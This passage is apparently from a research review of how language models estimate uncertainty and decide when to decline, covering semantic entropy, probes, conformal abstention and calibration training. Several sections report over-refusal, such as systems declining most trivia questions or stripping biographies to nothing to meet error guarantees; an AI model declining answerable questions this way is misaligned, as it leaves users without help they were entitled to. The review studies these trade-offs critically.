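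Without grouping, the model would look fairly uncertain about Mozart, whose birthday it gets right every time.

The method needs no training and works with any model, as long as the user can ask it the same question repeatedly. For those reasons, the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it as a safety check for medical systems. But generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing every pair in both directions can take another 90 checks by the smaller model.

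The method also depends on each question having one short, correct answer. "27 January 1756" entails "1756" but not the reverse, so two correct answers can end up in different groups. If someone asks for the name of one of Bach's children, a model that can name them all may give a different correct name each time.

Long answers make this worse, since two paragraphs rarely entail each other completely. In *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) therefore skip the grouping. They turn each of ten sampled answers into an embedding of length 1 and measure how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. If the embeddings z₁ to z_N are identical, their average has length ‖Σ zᵢ‖/N = 1, and this length falls towards zero as they spread out. A statistical model of directions converts the length into an uncertainty score.

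They report that their score matches or beats semantic entropy on short questions and beats it on science questions with pictures. However, on the short questions they counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. "4 March" would pass when the right answer is "12 March", because half of the words match. The embeddings of two nearby dates are probably also very similar, so the method may be better suited to long explanations than to questions about birthdays.

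### Missing knowledge or an ambiguous question

Samples can disagree because the question has more than one meaning. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, a model might answer 1603 half of the time and 2022 the other half. The semantic entropy is one bit, the same as if its answers were split evenly between 12 March and 21 March for the organist. Yet the model may reliably give the right date when the question specifies which queen is meant.

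Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove aleatoric. Ambiguity belongs to the second kind, and one can in principle separate it out by asking what would happen if the user clarified the question. If x is the question, y the answer and z the meaning that the user intended, then

H(y | x) = H(y | x, z) + I(y ; z | x)

H(y | x, z) is the uncertainty that remains after clarification, and I(y ; z | x) is the part that clarification removes. Naming the queen removes the entire bit of entropy in the Queen Elizabeth example, but clarification removes none in the organist example because it is already clear whom the user means. A good system would ask a follow-up question about the queen and search for the parish page about the organist, but it can't determine which to do from the entropy score alone.

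Estimating the two parts of the uncertainty requires a list of plausible meanings and several samples for each, which multiplies the computation needed. Gao and colleagues use less computation by altering the prompt in several ways, sampling answers to each version and combining them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this method cut calibration error by 30–70% on models such as GPT-4. However, a lower calibration error doesn't show which kind of uncertainty a score contains.

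### Confidence in words or numbers

The most direct method is to ask the model how sure it is. It works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens to the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early work in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to give its confidence as a percentage, such as "61%". Later researchers put the request in the prompt instead.

If the model states its confidence in words, someone has to convert them into numbers. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale on which "low" means 0.3, "medium" 0.5, "high" 0.7 and "very high" 1.0. A model that is right 95% of the time when it reports "very high" would count as slightly overconfident on this scale, so its measured calibration depends partly on the conversion.

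A single confidence score is also of little use for a long answer that contains one false claim. The same paper's method extracts each claim and has the model verify it separately. With about four claims per answer, this takes around six model calls instead of one. An alternative method, in which two models question each other for five rounds, takes about ten calls.

Results for stated confidence vary widely. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemma 3 27B mainly on trivia questions and found an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments in which stated confidence performed close to chance, while classifiers that read the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. The entropy of the model's token probabilities also did better than its stated confidence. In those cases,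 the model had information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether Gemma computes its confidence in an answer only when it has to report it, or computes it while finishing the answer and retrieves it later. They took the model's internal state at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same place after a high-confidence answer. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping states between two high-confidence answers had much less effect.

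The line break mattered most in layers 21 to 26, while the place where the model reports its confidence mattered only in later layers. This suggests that Gemma evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the stored evaluation explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. Still, with an AUROC of 0.71, Gemma's stated confidence ranks a wrong answer above a correct one in more than a quarter of random pairs, if ties count half.

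### Classifiers on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. To train one, researchers collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the hidden state at the last token. The probe learns to predict the mark from the hidden state. Once trained, it can score an answer with almost no computation, but the method requires checked answers and access to the model's hidden states.

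The main risk is that a probe learns which questions are hard in one dataset rather than what an error looks like in general. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) by training probes on science questions and using them on trivia, and the reverse. On errors that varied from sample to sample, these probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. So at least part of what a probe learns carries over between subjects.

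### What the internal signal tracks

The success of probes shows that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, but a model may not use this information when it writes. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, studied a model that nobody had trained to express doubt. They trained it from scratch, with 318 million weights, on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century.

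They then wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event. In one of the last group, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying. For each prompt they measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives the text a lower probability per token. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for real events with an invented detail.

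The model's words did not reflect this difference. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues think the model learned such phrases as a courtesy, because officials in classical texts often open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. They call the difference only suggestive, since it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

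They ran similar tests on four English and three Japanese models. Counting their own model, six of the eight had higher perplexity on invented history than on real history, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. For example, GPT-2 XL, the largest English model, gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion.

This is fairly good evidence that small models don't learn to express doubt from ordinary text alone. It is weaker evidence that they can distinguish real events from invented ones. Some phrases from the real events appeared dozens of times in the training text, while the researchers found no trace of the invented events they looked up. The perplexity gap may therefore partly reflect familiar phrases. Chen and colleagues also detected doubt by searching for keywords, and all eight models are tiny by current standards.

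Commercial chatbots are trained to decline some questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the effect of this training on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by tracing which internal features, or patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, led to each answer. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress this default, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize.

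To confirm that these features cause the behaviour, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. Claude then claimed quite consistently that he plays chess. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features in a small Google model.

This mechanism can fail because it responds to a familiar name, whether or not the model has learned the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude recognised him and named a famous paper that he did not write. The model would probably decline to give the birthday of an unfamiliar parish organist, but it might guess that of a minor composer whose name appears in many concert programmes, even if the date was not in its training data. This fits the HalluHard results, in which models tended to abstain on invented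 subjects and answer wrongly on obscure real ones. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Newer models may also work differently.

A model can also fail to give an answer that is partly present in its activations. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight open models with one to eight billion weights on 500 questions each. Whenever a model chose a wrong first token, they tried to read the correct one from its middle layers. They counted the correct token as readable if it scored higher than every decoy. Each test used up to eight decoys, which were correct answers to other questions of the same type.

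A trained probe ranked the correct token above eight decoys in 27–31% of these failures. Guessing would succeed about one time in nine, and a control probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10–15% of cases. Two other methods of reading the layers gave rates between 23% and 43%. But all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, so the share of errors with a hidden correct answer is uncertain.

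Ruscio and Thompson then raised the correct token's support in the network's final state to a level typical of the model's successful answers. This produced the correct first token in 83–92% of failures, whether or not that token had been readable before, but the full correct answer in only 31–38%. The method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it is not a remedy.

In a more telling experiment, they found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one prompt format led to the right answer and another to a wrong first token. Copying the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, corrected the first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%. Whether a model appears to know a fact can therefore depend on how the prompt is written. A confidence estimate based on a single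 prompt may miss this, so rewording the question is probably a useful check.

### When the model's knowledge changes

Even a good internal signal can go out of date. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and calculated

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then compared J with whether the model's answer was right. In Qwen2.5 models, this judgment was strongest about two thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research had found facts mainly about one third of the way through, so a model might gain facts without its judgment of what it knows changing.

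Fu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning seven models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of J fell in six. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B, which gained 12 points of accuracy while its AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, almost to chance. Some models became too cautious about questions they could now answer, and larger ones tended to become overconfident.

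They also tested whether other methods would perform better. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and measured its confidence on 1,000 questions it had not seen. EliCal, in the table below, is an existing method that trains a model to express calibrated confidence.

| Source of confidence | AUROC before the update | AUROC after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgment (J) | 0.688 | 0.519 |
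| Token probability | 0.730 | 0.541 |
| EliCal | 0.810 | 0.644 |
| Stated confidence on a ten-step scale | not reported | 0.529 |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | not reported | 0.567 |
| Semantic entropy | not reported | 0.526 |

This update raised accuracy on the 5,000 training questions from 68.0% to 87.4% but lowered it on the unseen ones from 67.2% to 54.6%, so the model had also lost knowledge. Forgetting does not fully explain the loss of discrimination, however, because the AUROC of J still fell to 0.603 with a gentler fine-tuning method that kept accuracy on unseen questions at 67.9%.

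Retraining the judgment after the update brought its AUROC back to 0.809. That is no better than EliCal achieved on the original model, so the advantage of the new training is that it adapts to changes in the model. The practical lesson for anyone who runs a chatbot is to measure confidence again after every update, because an earlier estimate may no longer work.

In another test, Fu and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B write part of a solution to a mathematics problem before judging whether it could solve the problem. The more it had written, the closer J moved to 0 or 1. But they compared J with the model's own final yes-or-no judgment, not with whether the solution was right. The test therefore shows that reasoning makes the model's judgments firmer, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

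### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose a model has learned from several websites that a composer was born on 12 May, when the correct date is 12 March. It gives 12 May a high probability, repeats it in every sample and confirms it when asked. The forum post on Gemma 2 2B has a real example of a confident error, in which the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested how well four methods detect self-consistent and inconsistent errors, using four models with 7 to 14 billion weights and two question sets. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

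| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy goes from one of the best methods to the worst. This follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can score lower. Correct answers that vary a little are therefore rated more likely to be wrong than the errors are. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method only for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both arbitrary and wrong. Token probability and P(True) also do much worse on these errors, which is more informative because their definitions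 don't force that result.

Probes keep a useful part of their accuracy on self-consistent errors, so a repeated error and knowledge are not identical inside the network. But probes too did worse on these errors in every comparison, and someone outside the model had to mark their training answers right or wrong.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models. These models date from 2024, and the counts depend on how much randomness the researchers allowed when sampling, since more randomness would make some of the consistent answers vary.

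Asking a different model helps, because models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave one model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) · s_own + λ · s_other

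The weight given to the second model, λ, was chosen by testing values between 0 and 1 on separate questions. On self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions, a probe of its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised this to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best setting was λ = 1, which leaves out Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states.

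Some of this gain may arise because the larger model stores more of the answers. But adding a Llama model with only three billion parameters also raised the score, to 0.845. Used alone, the Llama model scored 0.813, almost as high as the probe on the model that wrote the answers. Probes may therefore rely partly on which kinds of question and answer tend to go wrong, as well as on any sign of the model's own uncertainty.

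A second model is a useful check only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. If a parish secretary typed the wrong birthday for the organist on a page that both models learned from, they will agree on the wrong date and can both be confident about it.

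## Deciding when to answer and when to decline

A system that estimates its confidence still needs a rule for when to answer. A designer can derive the rule from how much harm an error would do, or find it by testing the system on questions with known answers. Some testing methods also mathematically guarantee a limit on errors for similar questions. But strict limits make a system decline many questions it would have answered correctly, and the guarantee can fail when users start asking different kinds of questions.

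### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model is right with probability c, answering earns on average

c − L · (1 − c)

points. This is more than zero only when

c > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for an error is 3 points, the threshold t is 0.75. If it is 9 points, the threshold is 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. A random guess at the organist's birthday is right once in 365 times, so a penalty L of more than 1/364 of a point is enough to make it no longer worthwhile.

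The calibrated model from the first section got nine of ten birthdays right at a confidence of 0.9 and two of ten at 0.2. With L = 3, if it answers all 20 questions, it earns 11 points and loses 27, for a total of −16. If it answers only the ten at 0.9, it earns 9 and loses 3, for a total of 6.

The rule fails if the model's confidence is wrong. Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence but is right only 60% of the time. At the reported confidence, answering should gain 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points per question, so the model answers. It actually averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, which is worse than declining every time.

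Declining may also do harm, for example when a user urgently needs an answer. If the model loses *a* points for declining, the threshold falls to (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 and *a* = 1, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.5.

This approach is much older than language models. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to design machines that read printed characters. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the general cost-based model of declining. OpenAI now proposes the same scoring for language models, with a penalty for wrong answers that depends on how confident a model should be before it answers.

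### Trading coverage for fewer errors

The penalty for a wrong answer, L, can be hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver when it is unsure. Instead of choosing L, a designer can set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many questions as possible within it.

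Each threshold gives a coverage (the share of questions answered) and a selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured several points on it for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using the network's highest category probability as its confidence:

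| Target for selective risk | Measured selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.7% | 97.8% |
| No declining | 6.5% | 100% |

The measured curve rises with coverage and lies between two extremes. Risk would be 6.5% at every level of coverage if confidence were unrelated to correctness. If confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, risk would stay at zero until coverage reached 93.5%, the network's accuracy.

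The table also shows that avoiding each additional error requires declining more photographs that the network would have got right. Of the first 2% of photographs that the network declines, it would have got about 40% wrong. To lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.9%, it has to decline another 6% of all photographs, and only about 9% of those would have been errors. At the strictest setting, roughly three quarters of the photographs it declines are over-refusals.

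El-Yaniv and Wiener named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They showed that a system can learn never to err on the cases it answers under ideal conditions, where the training labels contain no mistakes and the correct rule is among those the system considers. The system can then keep every rule that fits its training data and answer only where all of them agree.

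This result helps little with arbitrary facts. If the parish page is missing from the training text, every possible birthday for the organist fits the data, so the rules never agree and the system always declines. Real training text also contains mistakes such as the secretary's typo, so language models don't meet the result's conditions.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method works without these conditions, but it allows a small error rate. It takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. It sorts the examples by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and counts the errors above it. It then uses that count to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If this upper limit is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold; otherwise, it tries a higher one.

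The upper limit b is the error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ. For m accepted examples with no errors at all, it solves

(1 − b)^m = δ

If the model gives 300 answers without an error and δ = 0.05, b is about 1%, so one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 1%. Because the method tries several thresholds, it divides δ among them. Geifman and El-Yaniv set the total δ to 0.001, and the measured risk stayed below the calculated limit at all six targets.

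### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods also use a set of solved examples, called a calibration set, to limit errors. They work with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used a conformal method to decide when Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, should decline to answer.

They first collected questions with known answers and had the model answer each one. To score an answer, they sampled ten more answers and asked the model how many of them agreed with it. For each possible threshold λ, they then counted the calibration questions that the model would answer wrongly. With n calibration questions and a maximum error rate of α, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

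(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here is an invented example with 99 calibration questions:

| Samples that must agree | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 30 | 31% |
| 5 | 80 | 15 | 16% |
| 8 | 60 | 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 5% |

For a limit of 10%, the method requires eight of the ten samples to agree. The added 1 covers the possibility that the model answers the next question wrongly. The method assumes that this question comes from the same source as the other 99 and is therefore equally likely to be any of the 100, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. If so, the model has on average at most a 10% chance of answering it wrongly.

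Because of the added 1, a strict limit also requires a minimum number of examples. With 15 calibration questions, the formula gives at least 1/16, or 6.3%, even if the model makes no errors. The system must then decline everything to meet a 5% limit, as it did in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' experiments with 10 and 15 questions.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is lower than the selective risk. In the invented example, the system gets 9 of its 60 answers wrong, or 15%, but still meets the 10% limit. The method uses this measure because raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers. Raising it can increase the selective risk, however, if most of the answers removed are correct. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that Geifman and El-Yaniv's search can therefore miss a threshold that meets the target.

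They tested the method on trivia questions, which have short answers, and on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, which often drew long ones. They tried three measures: the count of matching samples, an expected count based on the model's probabilities for each possible count, and the token probability of the answer. The table gives results for the largest calibration sets, with 800 trivia questions and 3,200 puzzles. The last column gives the share of answered questions that the model got wrong.

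| Questions and limit | Score | Declined | Answered wrongly, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 20% | Match count | 14.0% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| Trivia, 20% | Expected match count | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| Trivia, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | none given |
| Trivia, 10% | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| Trivia, 10% | Token probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |
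| Puzzles, 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Token probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |

The system met its limit every time, but sometimes only by declining a very large share of questions. Gemini Pro got about a fifth of the trivia questions wrong when it declined almost none. To halve that rate, it had to decline more than half of the questions, even with the best score. About 40% of all the trivia questions were then over-refusals.

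With the expected match count, the stricter trivia limit didn't make the answers more reliable. About a fifth were still wrong, so the system met the limit by answering fewer questions. The trivia test had only 200 questions, so this error rate is imprecise, but it shows that the guarantee doesn't ensure a system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since it could also meet the limit by declining questions at random.

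Using the plain match count, the system declined every trivia question. The count cannot exceed ten, and the model probably made too many errors on which all ten samples agreed. Tan and colleagues found such self-consistent errors very hard to detect.

The guarantee also depends on marking the calibration answers correctly. For the puzzles, the model itself judged whether an answer matched the correct one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of these judgments by hand and estimated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, a difference as large as the 5% limit.

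### Removing uncertain claims from long answers

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so declining the whole answer would discard the true ones too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead removes the least certain claims. GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into separate claims. It then wrote five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score depended on how many of those answers supported it.

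For a short biography of the organist, all five might confirm that she played the organ, four that she played in a parish church, and only one that she was born on 4 June. A threshold of three would remove the birthday and keep the rest. GPT-4 then merges the remaining claims into a new answer.

To find the threshold, the researchers marked every claim in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, they found the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. They then sorted these values from lowest to highest and took the one at position

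⌈(n + 1) · (1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 49 calibration answers and α = 0.2, this is the 40th value. A new answer from the same source has at least a 40-in-50 chance of needing a threshold no higher than that. Its remaining claims will therefore all be true with a probability of at least 80%, provided that merging them doesn't add any errors.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on biographies, general questions and mathematics problems, with 50 examples of each. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims. Raising this share to 80% required removing about half of the claims. For the general questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics, removing about 10% of the steps had the same effect, though a solution with a missing step may no longer reach an answer.

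Some of the shortened biographies kept little of the original. The first answer about the Japanese actor Katsunosuke Hori gave his date and place of birth and named several of his roles. The shortened one only described him as an actor and voice actor known for anime and video games. For the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, nothing of the biography remained, and the answer just expressed uncertainty and suggested using a search engine. Such answers may meet the guarantee without being useful to the person who asked.

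The researchers also tested a looser standard that allows some false claims, for example up to 30% of those in a biography. This let the system keep only slightly more of each answer.

### What an average leaves out

The 80% guarantee is an average over many similar answers and over the calibration sets that the researchers could have drawn. The chance that a particular answer is free of errors may be much lower than 80% if its subject is obscure, and higher if its subject is famous. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the measured share of correct answers typically varied by about nine percentage points. Part of this variation came from testing on only 25 answers.

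The average can also hide a group of users whom the system serves badly. Suppose a system answers 1,000 birthday questions, 900 about famous people and 100 about people like the organist. If it gets 2% of the first group wrong and 80% of the second, its overall error rate is 9.8%. The system meets a 10% limit even though most of its answers about obscure people are false.

If the system later gets equal numbers of both kinds of question, its error rate rises to 41%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The guarantee no longer applies because the new questions don't resemble the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge both problems and point to conformal methods for particular groups and for changing data, which they expect researchers could adapt to language models.

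### When the questions change

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested how well a system answers unfamiliar questions. The system was BERT, an early Google language model, trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which covered subjects such as news and trivia. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18–48% of those in the other datasets.

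BERT's confidence did not fall enough on unfamiliar questions to reflect its lower accuracy. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1.5, the threshold for answering is 0.6. At that confidence, BERT would gain an average of 0.5 points per answer on SQuAD and lose almost 0.4 on the unfamiliar questions.

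To correct this, the researchers trained a second, much simpler classifier to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used BERT's five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training examples came from SQuAD and one other dataset, but not from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. The table shows what share of the questions each method could answer at a given accuracy.

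| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The classifier helped, but its ranking was still far from perfect, especially at 90% accuracy. Some of its success came from passage length, which varies between datasets. Without passage length as an input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise unfamiliar sources, and passage length would not help much if passages in new sources were similar in length to those in familiar ones.

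When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from an unfamiliar dataset, BERT's own probability did almost as well as the classifier. The probability was useful for ranking answers to one kind of question, but answers with the same probability were correct more often for some kinds than for others. A company that opens its chatbot to a new type of customer may therefore need new calibration questions, even if the old threshold worked well.

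Some of the errors came from the marking. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers marked wrong and found that 62 were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected wording. BERT is long obsolete, so its results don't apply to current chatbots. But newer models can have a similar problem even when the questions stay the same, because an update like those in Fu and colleagues' experiments can make an old threshold unreliable.

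Neither method could reliably recognise questions that a passage doesn't answer. With the best possible threshold, the classifier scored 54.0% on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and BERT's own probability scored 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for a trivial baseline. BERT's training data contained only answerable questions. A system that searches a knowledge store needs to recognise unanswerable ones whenever it retrieves a page about the organist that doesn't mention her birthday.

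## Training models to report their uncertainty

A threshold is of little use if a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. Rewarding a model only for correct answers during further training tends to push its stated confidence towards certainty. Models trained with other rewards have learned to decline more selectively or to state more accurate confidence, but the gains shrink on questions unlike those used in training.

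### What ordinary training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the 2023 GPT-4 measurement mentioned earlier, calibration worsened after this further training. That measurement used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show what happens to the confidence that a model states.

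Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and also tested them on six other question sets. Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison in mathematics, using a smoothed version of calibration error. The table gives values before and after training.

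| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Six other sets | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | Six other sets | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 |
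| Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 29.1% → 36.1% | 0.63 → 0.56 |

Accuracy explains much of the pattern in these seemingly mixed results. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and error gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. By that estimate, confidence rose to between 0.94 and 1.00 in all three of Damani and colleagues' models and stayed at about 0.92 in Qwen3-4B. Calibration error fell only where accuracy rose more than confidence did.

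One version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained, but not to report its confidence. The researchers only added a sentence asking for a confidence number after each answer. The model reported near-certainty on almost every question, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

Training on example answers can also suppress abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the correct answers to questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark. Averaged over four closed-book tests, abstentions fell from about 15% of questions to zero, wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and correct answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. If the model's weights don't hold a person's birthday, an example with the right date mostly teaches the model to answer such questions with a date.

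Training models to reason at length may have a similar effect. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline to answer unsolvable ones.

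Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. Long reasoning also doesn't prevent a model from abstaining. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini both reason before answering, but gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more SimpleQA questions.

### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

An early way to train models to abstain was to show them examples of abstention. In the procedure described in *R-Tuning* (2023), researchers first ask the model questions with known answers and find the ones it gets wrong. They then change the target answers for those questions to an admission of uncertainty and fine-tune the model on the whole set. Tests on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion weights showed higher accuracy on the questions the models answered.

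The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the test measures what the model knows. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) points out that the original method asks each question only once. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, that question has a 30% chance of being labeled unknown. The paper also attributes some over-refusal to conflicting labels. When the model represents two questions similarly but one is labeled known and the other unknown, it learns to decline both.

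Wei and colleagues used a more forgiving version as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label only if all 256 were wrong. This makes the opposite mistake, because it can count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that picked birthdays evenly at random would give the organist's correct birthday at least once in 256 tries about half of the time.

Even accurate labels go out of date during fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, but the labels still describe the model as it was before training. The model may become able to answer a question marked "I don't know" or lose the ability to answer one marked as known.

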